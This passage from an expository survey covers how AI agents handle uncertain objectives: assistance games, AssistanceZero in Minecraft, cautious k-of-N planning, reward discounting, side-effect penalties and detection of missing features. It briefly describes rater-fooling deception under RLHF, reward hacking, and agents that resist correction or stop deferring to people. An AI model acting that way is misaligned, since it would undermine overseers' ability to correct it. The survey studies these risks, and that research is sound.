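Hadfield-Menell later tested a version of the idea with real people writing the rewards. Each person could write a separate reward for each of five maps instead of one reward for all five, and the robot multiplied the five likelihoods together to infer one underlying objective. Thirty people recruited online tried both methods. Writing separate rewards took them less time and produced rewards that worked better on 100 new maps. They rated its ease of use 5.49 out of 7 on average, against 2.35 for writing one reward.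 Sixty people who set rewards for a robot arm moving near a person, a vase and a table also did better with separate rewards. However, the researchers showed participants a path and asked for a reward that would reproduce it, so the participants were not expressing wishes of their own.

### The assistance game

Inverse reward design has the robot interpret a reward that somebody has already written. An *assistance game* lets the evidence keep arriving while the robot works. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It has:

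- a set of states S, with a set of actions for the person and another for the robot;
- a transition rule, which now depends on both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) that depends on the state, both actions and the parameter θ;
- a probability for each combination of starting state and θ, and a discount factor.

The person learns θ at the start and the robot does not, although both know the prior probability of each value. At every step, both observe the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. θ never changes during the game. In the tidying example, the reward would favor leaving the jigsaw alone under one value of θ and clearing it away under another.

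Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, so no one has to specify teaching or learning as a separate goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this in a game where a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

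Suppose θ is 0.49. Acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 from her own production and gains 4.1 from the robot's. In the best joint solution she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55, whereas an expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only at 0.5.

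The same advantage appeared in simulations where a robot learned a reward by watching someone steer across a grid. Across 500 randomly drawn rewards, the robot estimated the reward better from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations designed to score well. An expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while a teacher also visited the other good spots. Teaching worked best when the robot expected the teacher to be fairly good but not perfect. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it expected perfection, it couldn't tell apart the many rewards that would lead to the same path.

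Two-player problems with private information are generally very hard to solve. Assistance games are easier because the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that any assistance game reduces to a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), an MDP in which a single decision-maker cannot see the whole state. The hidden state combines the ordinary state with θ, so ten arrangements of the room and two candidate objectives make 20 hidden states. Some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's probabilities for θ, so the robot doesn't need to remember everything it has seen.

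In this POMDP, the single decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who tells the person what to do under each possible θ. With five actions and ten values of θ, the coordinator must choose among 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, sets of instructions at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential growth by using the fact that the person has full information, and it also drops the assumption that she is rational. However, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a repeated version no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the best joint result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can program the person to follow her half of the solution.

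### When asking pays

In an assistance game, asking a question is another action, and the robot can compare its value with the values of its other actions. Let p be the probability that clearing the jigsaw is bad. As before, clearing it scores +1 if the owner doesn't mind and −10 if she does, and leaving it scores 0. Suppose she answers truthfully and interrupting her lowers the score by 0.5.

- Clearing the jigsaw is worth (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10) = 1 − 11p.
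- Leaving it is worth 0.
- Asking is worth (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 − p, because the robot clears the jigsaw only if she says that it may.

Asking beats clearing when p is above 0.05 and beats leaving when p is below 0.5.

| p | Clear | Leave | Ask | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.48 | Clear |
| 0.20 | −1.20 | 0 | 0.30 | Ask |
| 0.70 | −6.70 | 0 | −0.20 | Leave |

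The range is centred below even odds. A 10% chance of harm justifies a question because the harm is ten times the benefit, while at 60% the robot does better to leave the jigsaw alone without bothering her. If a question reduces the payoff by c, asking is best for p between c/10 and 1 − c. That range shrinks as c grows and disappears at c = 10/11, or about 0.91, above which asking is never best.

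A less reliable answer also narrows the range of p in which asking is worthwhile. Suppose that when the owner minds, she still says "fine" one time in ten because she isn't listening. Asking is then worth 0.5 − 2p, so it stops being worthwhile at p = 0.25 instead of 0.5. A robot that wrongly believed her answers were perfect would keep asking above p = 0.25 and sometimes clear a jigsaw she wanted kept.

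*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this reasoning to conversation. It represents what the user wants in ordinary language, and the agent's reward is the value of the final result minus a penalty for the user's and the agent's actions along the way. The agent asks a question when it expects doing so to increase this reward.

### Building houses in Minecraft

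For almost a decade, researchers solved assistance games only in small settings, with about ten possible objectives or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger game, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft. They wanted an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. That method rewards deception because raters can be fooled, and training a system to produce highly rated single answers gives it little reason to ask what the user meant.

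The person sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, but the assistant doesn't see it. The two build on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and over 20,000 possible actions. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns +1, and each incorrect one earns −1. The assistant can help with some tasks while knowing little about the goal, such as digging out a foundation once the person has marked its outline, but it needs to know more to decorate.

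Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using a simulated person as its partner. The assistant learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lowered its reward, which also depended on what the person did. Even after the researchers adjusted the reward and the training, the assistant built only 7.2% of the house.

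AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. This search requires the outcome and reward of each move. The rules of chess supply this information, but an assistant isn't given the person's next action or the goal, so AssistanceZero learns to predict both. A neural network takes in everything that has happened so far and outputs promising actions for the assistant, an estimate of future reward, a probability for each type of block in each cell of the finished house, and a probability for each action the person might take next.

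During the search, the program tries an action for the assistant, draws a likely response from its predictions about the person, and calculates the expected reward by averaging over its predictions about the house. It repeats this many times, concentrating on actions that have turned out well. Training then adjusts the network so that its suggested actions match the results of the search and its predictions match the person's actions and the actual house.

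With the simulated person used for PPO, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search after training, so its advantage did not come from extra computation during use.

They then compared it with assistants trained more like current commercial systems. One learned to predict what a builder would do next, from 10,000 simulated building sessions with the blueprints removed, and acted only when it was confident, much as a code-completion tool does. Another started from that model and received further training on recordings of an expert human helper. A more realistic simulated person gave these results:

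| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen participants then each built the same house five times. After one practice build, they worked in a random order alone, with the assistant that imitated an expert, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player. They didn't know which assistant they had. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human player 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and the person broke one extra block, it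 broke the rest.

This is good evidence that an agent can act usefully on a goal it has to infer, even when there are far too many possible goals to list. It is weaker evidence that assistance games beat the usual training for chatbots, because Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero only with the imitation stage of that training. They found it hard to apply human ratings to single moves such as stepping left or up. They propose extending the method to language models by treating messages as actions and having a second model, which is given the task, judge whether the conversation accomplished it.

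### Whether the agent can know how people behave

An agent that infers an objective from behaviour needs to know how the objective leads to the behaviour, as the example of the owner's bad knee showed. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the robot should conclude from one action depends on the person's entire policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. Hadfield-Menell studies a game in which a person uses her actions as a code to tell the robot what she has found out about her options. If the robot reads the code correctly, the two can do as well as possible, but if it expects a different code, the result can be arbitrarily bad.

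Laidlaw and colleagues faced this problem because they trained their assistant with a simulated person. They compared eight ways of simulating people. Two of these assumed that people pursue the goal almost optimally, and both predicted real players' actions badly. After five minutes of building alone, these simulated people had completed about 96% of the house, while real people had completed 42%. Assistants trained with these two models also did worst when paired with the other simulated people.

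Laidlaw and colleagues answer the objection by learning the model of human behaviour from data. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and trained a network to imitate them. The network predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, finishing 17% of a house in five minutes, apparently because small errors accumulated. When they combined imitation with a search for rewarding actions, the model finished 44%, close to the human figure, and predicted actions nearly as well. They used this combined model to train the assistant that later helped real people, so a usable model of behaviour can come from a small amount of data.

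The reply works in Minecraft partly because the researchers knew the goal in every recording, which was the blueprint on the player's screen. The network could therefore learn how people act given a goal. No similar record exists of what someone wants from her living room. To infer it from her behaviour, a researcher would already need a model of how people act given a goal, which is what the data were supposed to provide. People's behaviour may also change as they find out what they like. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier methods that model people's mistakes all assume that a person follows the same policy throughout.

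In an assistance game, the robot is uncertain *which* reward function the person has but assumes that she has one. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to this assumption. The experiments with people could not test it, because Laidlaw and colleagues gave each builder a blueprint and Hadfield-Menell gave each designer a path to reproduce. The owner of the jigsaw may never have considered what should happen to half-finished things. If the robot asks her, she may form a preference only as she answers, in which case there was no earlier one to infer.

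## The view that the agent should act cautiously across candidate objectives

Suppose the owner is away for the week, or has never thought about half-finished jigsaws. The robot still has to decide what to do with this one without an answer. Skalse and colleagues proved that some ambiguities remain even with unlimited data. Researchers who favour caution conclude that the robot should choose actions that are acceptable whichever candidate objective is right, and should avoid closing off options it may want later. Keeping options open helps only if the robot eventually learns more, but choosing acceptable actions makes sense even if it never does.

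### Planning for the worst part of a sample

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that receive rewards only during training, as most current systems do. Once deployed, such an agent can't try an action on a new object and see what reward it gets.

One method trains many neural networks to predict the reward, each from a different random start, and treats each network as one candidate objective. The networks' predictions agree on familiar cases but differ on unfamiliar ones.

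The agent then plans by the *k-of-N* rule:

1. Draw N reward functions at random from the collection.
2. Work out how the current policy would score under each, and average the k lowest scores.
3. Adjust the policy to raise that average, then repeat with a fresh draw.

Setting k equal to N gives ordinary averaging. Setting k to 1 and N to a large number comes close to planning for the worst candidate, as the robot in Lavaland did.

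For the jigsaw, suppose the robot draws 20 reward functions. Nineteen give +1 for clearing it, one gives −10, and all of them give 0 for leaving it alone.

| k | Average of the worst k scores for clearing | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | (19 − 10)/20 = 0.45 | Clear |
| 12 | (11 − 10)/12 = 0.08 | Clear |
| 10 | (9 − 10)/10 = −0.10 | Leave |
| 1 | −10 | Leave |

Clearing and leaving tie at k = 11, where the choice flips. Samples vary, and if 5% of the networks score clearing below leaving, about 36% of samples of 20 will contain none of them. Over many rounds, though, the worst ten scores in each sample still average −0.1.

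This caution can lower the agent's expected reward. If the 5% figure is right, a robot that leaves the jigsaw gives up an expected 0.45 to avoid an unlikely loss of 10. The method doesn't determine whether that is a good trade. Mohammedalamen and colleagues leave the choice of k and N to the designer because some applications call for more caution than others.

### Clothing, letters and a blocked road

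In the first experiment by Mohammedalamen and colleagues, an agent sees a handwritten digit and picks one of eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit and earn a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. The eleventh always earns 0.25, so it works like asking for help. After training, the researchers showed the agent pictures of clothing and handwritten letters. An agent relying on a single network asked for help with the clothing less than 2% of the time, because it guessed a digit whenever it estimated that any of the ten guesses would earn more than 0.25.

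With k = 1 and N = 20, an agent that planned for each picture separately asked for help with 89% of the clothing and 68% of the letters. The letters it tried to name were ones that look like digits, such as *o*, *s* and *z*. It still named at least 96.9% of real digits correctly. When the agent had to make one plan for the whole set of new pictures, it asked for help with only 29% of the clothing and at most 6% of the letters. A network that is badly wrong about one shoe may be harmless on other pictures, so its average over thousands of pictures looks acceptable. The Lavaland robot had a similar weakness when it chose one worst candidate for a whole route.

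The next task removed the help action and made some digits riskier to name. A correct 9 earned 10 and a wrong one lost 1.22, while a correct 0 earned 1 and a wrong one lost 0.22. Random guessing would average −0.1 for every digit, but a wrong guess lost less on low digits. No one told the agent this, and the cautious versions still favoured lower digits when they saw clothing. A third task restored the help action, which earned a reward only when a signal was on and lost 1.22 otherwise. The cautious agents used it when the signal was on and went back to low digits when it was off.

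The agent needs enough training to show this kind of caution. It asked for help more often at lower k after training on 10% of the digits, but not after training on 1%, because at that point the networks hadn't yet learned that help reliably gave a reward of 0.25.

The last experiment used a small driving game. In training, obstacles appeared only on the shoulders of the road. Mohammedalamen and colleagues then put some on the road itself. The ordinary agents nearly always drove at full speed, as they had learned to. The cautious ones slowed down and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds, although nothing in the game labelled slow driving as safe.

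They slowed down because some of the networks had generalised from collisions on the shoulder to collisions on the road. There may be no such clue for the jigsaw. If clearing an object earned +1 every time in training, all the networks could easily predict about +1 for the jigsaw too. The lowest of the twenty predictions would then give no warning, and the −10 in the table would have to come from another source. The method also needs a complete table of states and exact knowledge of what each action does, which rules out most real homes for now.

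### Discounting a reward when its judges disagree

An agent can also use disagreement to shrink a reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* scores each action as

J = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

Here μ is the average estimate of return from five learned estimators, σ_m is the disagreement among them, and σ_h is the disagreement among three annotators. λ, α and β set how heavily disagreement counts. In the main experiments λ is 2 and α and β are each 0.5, which reduces the denominator to 1 + σ_m + σ_h.

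The twenty jigsaw scores have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of about 2.5, so J is about 0.13. That is still higher than the 0 for leaving the jigsaw, so the robot clears it. Division can change which of two good actions scores higher, but it can't turn a positive score negative. When the average score is negative, uncertainty makes a bad action score higher. An action that the agent is sure is worth −4 keeps that score, while one with the same average and a disagreement of 3 gets −1.

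In the experiments, the agent moves through grids with a goal worth 10 and traps that appear to be worth 4 but are bad under the true objective. In a 10 × 10 grid, a standard learner made about 4,290 trap visits over the last 100 episodes of training, and the discounting agent made 274, or 93.6% fewer. The discounting agent's average reward was also lower, at 1.23 compared with about 166 for the standard learner. Much of that difference came from traps, but an agent that walked straight to the goal would score about 8, so the discounting agent apparently often failed to reach it.

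A more informative test compared the full method with partial versions in a smaller grid. An ordinary learner made 16.2 trap visits. Measuring both kinds of disagreement without acting on them reduced this only to 13.5, while the full method, which also acted on them, made almost none.

These results need some care because the annotators were simulated, and one of them gave much more erratic scores at the traps than elsewhere. The experiment therefore assumes, as the method does, that people disagree where the reward is wrong. The reported numbers are also not fully consistent. A second table for the 10 × 10 grid gives 141 trap visits for the baseline and 10 for the new method. The paper reports a gap of 3.2 between the agent's observed and true returns, but the returns it lists, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

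### Keeping options open until the objective arrives

The methods above choose an action as if the agent's uncertainty were permanent. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) assume instead that the person will eventually explain what she wants. In their *delayed specification* game, a kind of assistance game, the agent learns nothing about the true reward until step t, when the person reveals it in full. They compare the agent to a driver between fares, who waits where he can quickly reach many likely customers.

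The best policy for the waiting period follows from splitting the return at step t. If the true reward is R, the expected return is

E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗV*_R(sₜ) ]

where sᵢ is the state at step i and V*_R(sₜ) is the best return the agent can get from state sₜ once it knows R. Now average over the candidates. Before step t the agent behaves the same way whichever candidate is true, so only the average reward R̄ matters there. From step t onwards it does whatever is best for the actual R, so the last term becomes the average of the *best achievable* returns:

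E[ R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R̄(sₜ₋₁) ] + E[ γᵗ × average over R of V*_R(sₜ) ]

The first part rewards doing well on the robot's current best guess at the objective, and the second rewards being in a state from which it could do well on many candidate objectives. Boxing the jigsaw lowers the second part because the robot can't reassemble the puzzle the owner spent a week on.

Suppose clearing the jigsaw is worth +1 with probability 0.95 and −10 otherwise, counted once, when the robot clears it. Clearing it now has an expected value of 0.45. If the robot waits until the owner says at step t whether she minds, and clears the jigsaw only if she doesn't, the expected value today is 0.95γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, waiting is better if she answers within seven steps (0.454 at step seven) and worse if she takes eight (0.409). Turner and colleagues find that as the expected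 delay grows without limit, the agent can do no better than maximise the average reward, which is Russell's point about averaging with the delay made explicit.

The problem becomes much easier to solve if the person has a fixed probability p of speaking at each step. The agent can then treat the waiting period as an ordinary MDP with the reward (1 − p)R̄(s) + p × (average over R of V*_R(s)) and the discount factor (1 − p)γ. The more likely the person is to speak soon, the more weight the agent gives to its future options relative to its current guess about the objective.

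An earlier method, *attainable utility preservation*, works in a similar way without a list of plausible objectives. It gives the agent n auxiliary rewards, often random ones, and penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Q*ᵢ(s, a) − Q*ᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the specified reward. Q*ᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could get under auxiliary reward i by taking action a now and acting optimally for i afterwards, and ∅ means doing nothing for a step.

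Suppose the robot has two auxiliary rewards, one given while the jigsaw stays out and one given for clear floor. Clearing the jigsaw lowers the return the robot could get from the first from 8 to 0 and raises the return from the second from 4.5 to 5, an average change of 4.25. With λ = 0.5, the penalty is about 2.1, which outweighs the +1 for clearing. Picking up a sock leaves the first return at 8 and raises the second by the same 0.5, so the penalty is only about 0.1 and the robot picks it up. The penalty works even if neither auxiliary reward matches what the owner wants, because many different goals depend on not destroying things.

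Turner and colleagues show that the delayed specification game has a solution of a similar form. The agent maximises

R̄(sᵢ) − (p/(1 − p)) × average over R of [ V*_R(baseline state at step i) − V*_R(sᵢ) ]

where the baseline state is the one the agent would have reached by following some other policy, such as doing nothing. The penalty weight λ plays roughly the part of p/(1 − p), which is 0.11 when p is 0.1 and 1 when p is 0.5. The match is loose. The attainable-utility penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, and Turner and colleagues have not derived it as a solution to their game.

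They tested it in two small grids, revealing the true reward at step 10. In one grid the quickest route to the goal pushes a crate irreversibly into a corner, and in the other the agent may bump into a person. They scored the penalised agent and an ordinary one under 1,000 random true rewards. The penalised agent did better in 78% of cases in the crate grid but only 49% in the other, a difference they could not explain. When the true reward favoured reaching the goal and punished the side effect, the penalised agent scored 472 and 495 points higher than the ordinary one in the two grids. When they reversed the sign of that reward, making the true objective the opposite of the one the agent expected, it scored only 2 and 20 points lower.

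### Candidates that share no scale

Averaging scores across candidates makes sense only if the scores are in the same units. If one candidate's numbers are all a thousand times larger, it will dominate the average for no good reason. The owner might supply an exchange rate by saying how many tidy evenings would make up for one ruined jigsaw. Candidates that express different moral theories may have no exchange rate.

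Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, propose that each theory should influence the agent in proportion to its *credence*, the designer's degree of belief in it, regardless of the scale of its scores. This suggests using a vote, but Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem limits voting rules. Ideally, a rule would never pick an option when every voter prefers the same alternative, and never switch between two options merely because a third appears. As Ecoffet and Lehman state the theorem, any deterministic rule with both properties must let a single voter dictate the result.

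Two rules have been tested on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards someone else. A utilitarian theory counts every harm equally, while a rule-based theory counts only harms the agent causes.

In *Nash voting*, a separate learning program represents each theory and has a fixed number of votes to cast for or against actions. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. In a single trolley problem, the programs learned to vote tactically by using all their votes on their favourite action, so the theory with the higher credence won whether the trolley threatened two people or many. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row and did not know the stakes of the second, the programs learned to save votes if the first mattered less. Nash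 voting also almost never chose a compromise option that neither theory liked best.

*Variance voting* prevents tactics by computing the votes directly. It subtracts each theory's average score and divides by the typical spread of its scores, so that each has a comparable voice. Here is one decision from Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, with ten people on the track and equal credences. (The agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, switch it onto a track with two people, or do nothing.)

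| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Rule-based score | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Utilitarian vote | 0.83 | 0.58 | −1.41 |
| Rule-based vote | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Average vote | −0.27 | 0.49 | −0.21 |

Switching comes out best overall, although neither theory ranks it first. The table uses the spread within this one decision, but the real method uses the spread across all the situations the agent meets. A theory therefore has more influence on a decision when more than usual is at stake under that theory.

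Variance voting has a different flaw, which is that adding an option neither theory recommends can change the agent's choice. In a simpler case, an agent with 60% credence in the utilitarian theory can switch the trolley onto one person or let it hit ten. It switches. Suppose the agent can also press a button that harms a vast number of people, which scores −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the rule-based theory. Neither theory recommends pressing it, but the −300 stretches the utilitarian scale so much that the difference between one victim and ten almost vanishes. The agent then follows the rule-based theory and lets the trolley hit ten people. Nash voting did not have this problem in Ecoffet and Lehman's test, but its training was often unstable. They don't recommend either rule for every case. A designer who can't put the candidates on one scale has to decide which kind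 of error matters less.

### Whether a cautious agent would do anything at all

With enough candidates, at least one will condemn any given action, and an agent that heeds them all might never move.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues' results partly answer this objection. Their agents asked for help or slowed down in unfamiliar situations, but acted as normal on familiar digits. The k-of-N rule also evaluates inaction like any other action. If a pan is smoking on the stove, candidate objectives that score a kitchen fire at −50 count against doing nothing.

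In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) give a more general reply. Their agent considers a huge class of world models, each predicting both observations and rewards. At every step, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case result across them. It defers to a mentor, who might be a person, when the mentor's policy seems likely to earn sufficiently more reward or when every option has a worst case of zero.

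Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened, such as boxing a half-finished jigsaw. One of the agent's models matches reality exactly until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. No earlier observation can count against this model, so its probability stays at a fixed ratio c to that of the true model. If β is high enough, the model is always in the set, and the worst-case reward for boxing the jigsaw is zero. The agent therefore does something else or defers to the mentor. This works even if the designer never describes jigsaws or knows that they matter.

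The probability that the agent ever breaks this pattern is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the probability the agent initially assigned to the true model. If c and w are both 0.01, the designer must set β to at least 0.999999 to keep that probability at or below 1%. A long period under the mentor's control beforehand would raise w, which would allow a lower β.

On the concern that a cautious agent will do nothing, Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as its mentor and that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

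These results concern the long run, though, and don't establish when the agent becomes useful. The agent can also be computed only with very simple sets of models. The theorem covers every unprecedented event, good or bad, so once the agent rarely defers, it will probably do few things that neither it nor the mentor has done before, which is a handicap in an open world.

The attainable-utility penalty faces a narrower version of the objection, because it measures change against doing nothing. Suppose the kitchen will burn down unless the robot turns off the stove. Compared with doing nothing, turning it off greatly changes what the robot could achieve later, so the penalty discourages the robot from preventing the fire. Turner and colleagues admit that choosing the baseline "remains more of an art than a science". Proposals that allow a policy only if every version of a person prefers it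 to inaction also depend on what inaction would lead to.

The choice of baseline does not matter in the delayed specification game. The baseline state at step i depends on the starting state and the baseline policy, not on the agent's actions, so changing the baseline adds the same amount to every policy's score. The arbitrariness comes from comparing each action with doing nothing at that step and penalising gains as well as losses. Dropping those features brings back the risk that an agent rewarded for keeping its options open will resist correction to preserve them, a risk Turner and colleagues raise themselves.

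A more basic difficulty is that caution protects the jigsaw only if at least one candidate gives the agent a reason to protect it. Cohen and Hutter guarantee such a candidate by including every model in a broad class, but this makes their agent impossible to build. Mohammedalamen and colleagues' agent runs on ordinary computers, but its candidates depend on what its networks happened to learn in training, so they may not include one that gives it that reason.

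## The view that the agent must be able to discover new things that matter

Inference and caution both rely on a list of candidate objectives, and in an open world that list may omit what the owner cares about. Researchers who hold the third view want an agent that can notice what is missing and add it to the list.

### Certainty about the wrong answer

Suppose the household robot considers two possible objectives for its owner, tidiness and speed, but she actually cares about noise. The robot watches her choose between two ways of doing a chore on 20 occasions, and each time one way is tidier and the other is faster. She always picks the quieter way, which is the tidier one 12 times and the faster one 8 times.

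The robot assumes that people pick the option their objective favours 80% of the time. Each tidy choice therefore makes tidiness four times as likely relative to speed, and each fast choice does the reverse. If the robot starts with even odds, then after 12 tidy choices and 8 fast ones the odds are 4¹²/4⁸, or 256 to 1, in favour of tidiness. The robot is 99.6% sure that she wants tidiness, so at midnight it drags the sofa across the floorboards to sweep underneath.

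More evidence cannot correct this, because Bayes' rule multiplies starting probabilities, and the robot gave zero probability to the possibility that quietness matters. If it had started that possibility at just 0.001, the same 20 choices would have raised it to 99%. Planning for the worst candidate doesn't help either, since neither candidate counts noise as bad. And at 99.6% confidence, the robot expects to gain little from asking.

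Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, want the robot to check whether any of its candidate objectives is right. Another remedy is to start with a much longer list of candidates, but they argue that even a very rich set may leave something out, and that rebuilding the set whenever new data arrive risks fitting it too closely to the latest observations.

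### Noticing that no candidate fits

The robot could have seen from the 20 choices that something was wrong, because the tidiness candidate predicted only 12 of them, little better than chance. It missed this because it compared the candidates only with each other and treated the 80% figure as fixed.

Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate that figure. They assume a person takes an action with probability proportional to exp(−β × cost), where the cost depends on the candidate and β measures her reliability, much as it measured the designer's skill in inverse reward design. The robot keeps a probability for every combination of candidate and β. If her behaviour fits one candidate, the robot assigns most of the probability to that candidate with a high β. If it fits none of them, the robot infers a low β for every candidate. When the two ways of doing a chore differ by one unit of cost,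 80% reliability corresponds to β = ln 4, or 1.39. Her actual choices would give a β of 0.41 for tidiness and 0 for speed.

Twelve people tested this by guiding a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's candidate objectives combined three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When the participants steered clear of the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations produced a high β for the right candidate. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a feature no candidate included, β was low for every candidate.

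From a different starting position, however, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that those people were protecting the laptop. It would make the same mistake with an owner whose quiet choices were always tidy too. A longer list of candidates makes this mistake more likely, because one of the extra candidates may fit a single action by chance. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that only much more input from the person would reveal that something is missing from the list.

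A low β can also have other causes. People who tried to keep the cup near the table lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favoured lowering it to table height at once, so individual demonstrations looked random. An owner who made 12 tidy choices in March and 8 fast ones in June would produce the same estimates as the one who cares about noise.

People also correct a robot by pushing its arm as it works, and then it has to interpret the push immediately. Bobu and colleagues compare the push with the smallest one that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount:

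β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest equivalent push, k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ reflects how much people dislike effort. Suppose the robot knows only about the cup's height above the table. A push straight down changes the height efficiently, so β̂ is high. Twisting the arm to hold the cup upright changes the height a little, but a much gentler push would have done the same, so β̂ is low. The robot turns β̂ into a probability that its features explain the push, and scales its learning by that probability. At 0.1, it adjusts its weights a tenth as far as a standard method would.

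In a study with 12 participants, this method did as well as the standard one when the robot had the relevant feature, and significantly better when it didn't. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes in the robot's behaviour. They did not find it significantly better at understanding or completing the task. This makes sense, because learning less from a push doesn't reveal what the person meant by it. Bobu and colleagues suggest that in some settings the robot could ignore such corrections altogether. That is risky if the person is pushing the arm to prevent harm. Robots that are confident in the wrong candidates may also stop deferring to people.

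### Teaching the missing feature

A robot that has detected a gap can ask for help filling it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for *feature traces* when β falls below a threshold. A trace starts where the missing feature is strong and moves steadily to where it is absent. To teach distance from a laptop, a person places the robot's hand above the laptop and leads it away, then repeats this in other directions.

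A neural network learns the feature φ from these traces. It treats each pair of positions in a trace as a comparison, in which the earlier position s should rank above the later position s′:

P(s ranks above s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

The average trace in the experiments had 39 positions, which gives 39 × 38/2 = 741 comparisons. Ten traces of that length give over 7,000. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the earlier push it couldn't explain to adjust that weight.

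Bobu and colleagues compared feature traces with a network that learned a reward from full demonstrations, using 27 raw measurements of the arm and the objects around it. That network could in principle represent any feature of those measurements, so the comparison also tests the idea of starting with a very long list. In three tasks on a real arm, each with one feature missing, feature traces gave a reward closer to the true one at every amount of data. Their error also fell steadily with more data, unlike the network's.

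Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator. Rewards built from their features were more accurate than rewards learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. But the researchers had told the participants which feature to teach. An owner who shoves the robot away may not know exactly what bothered her, and Bobu and colleagues note that people may not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. A later extension, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), lets a person teach several features one at a time before the robot learns how to combine them.

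The new feature must also depend on something the robot can measure. The arm's measurements covered positions and angles. A robot without a microphone could not learn about noise itself, however many traces it received, though it might learn about something that usually accompanies noise, such as speed.

### Learning from an expert who knows more

An agent may also be unaware of relevant facts about the world, or of things it could do. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, describe a state by a set of variables, such as whether it is raining and whether the robot has an umbrella. The agent starts knowing only some of the variables and actions, and it cannot observe a variable until it learns that the variable exists. An expert who knows the whole problem helps the agent in three ways.

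- If the agent has been doing badly for a while, the expert names a better action than the one it just took. The agent may never have heard of that action.
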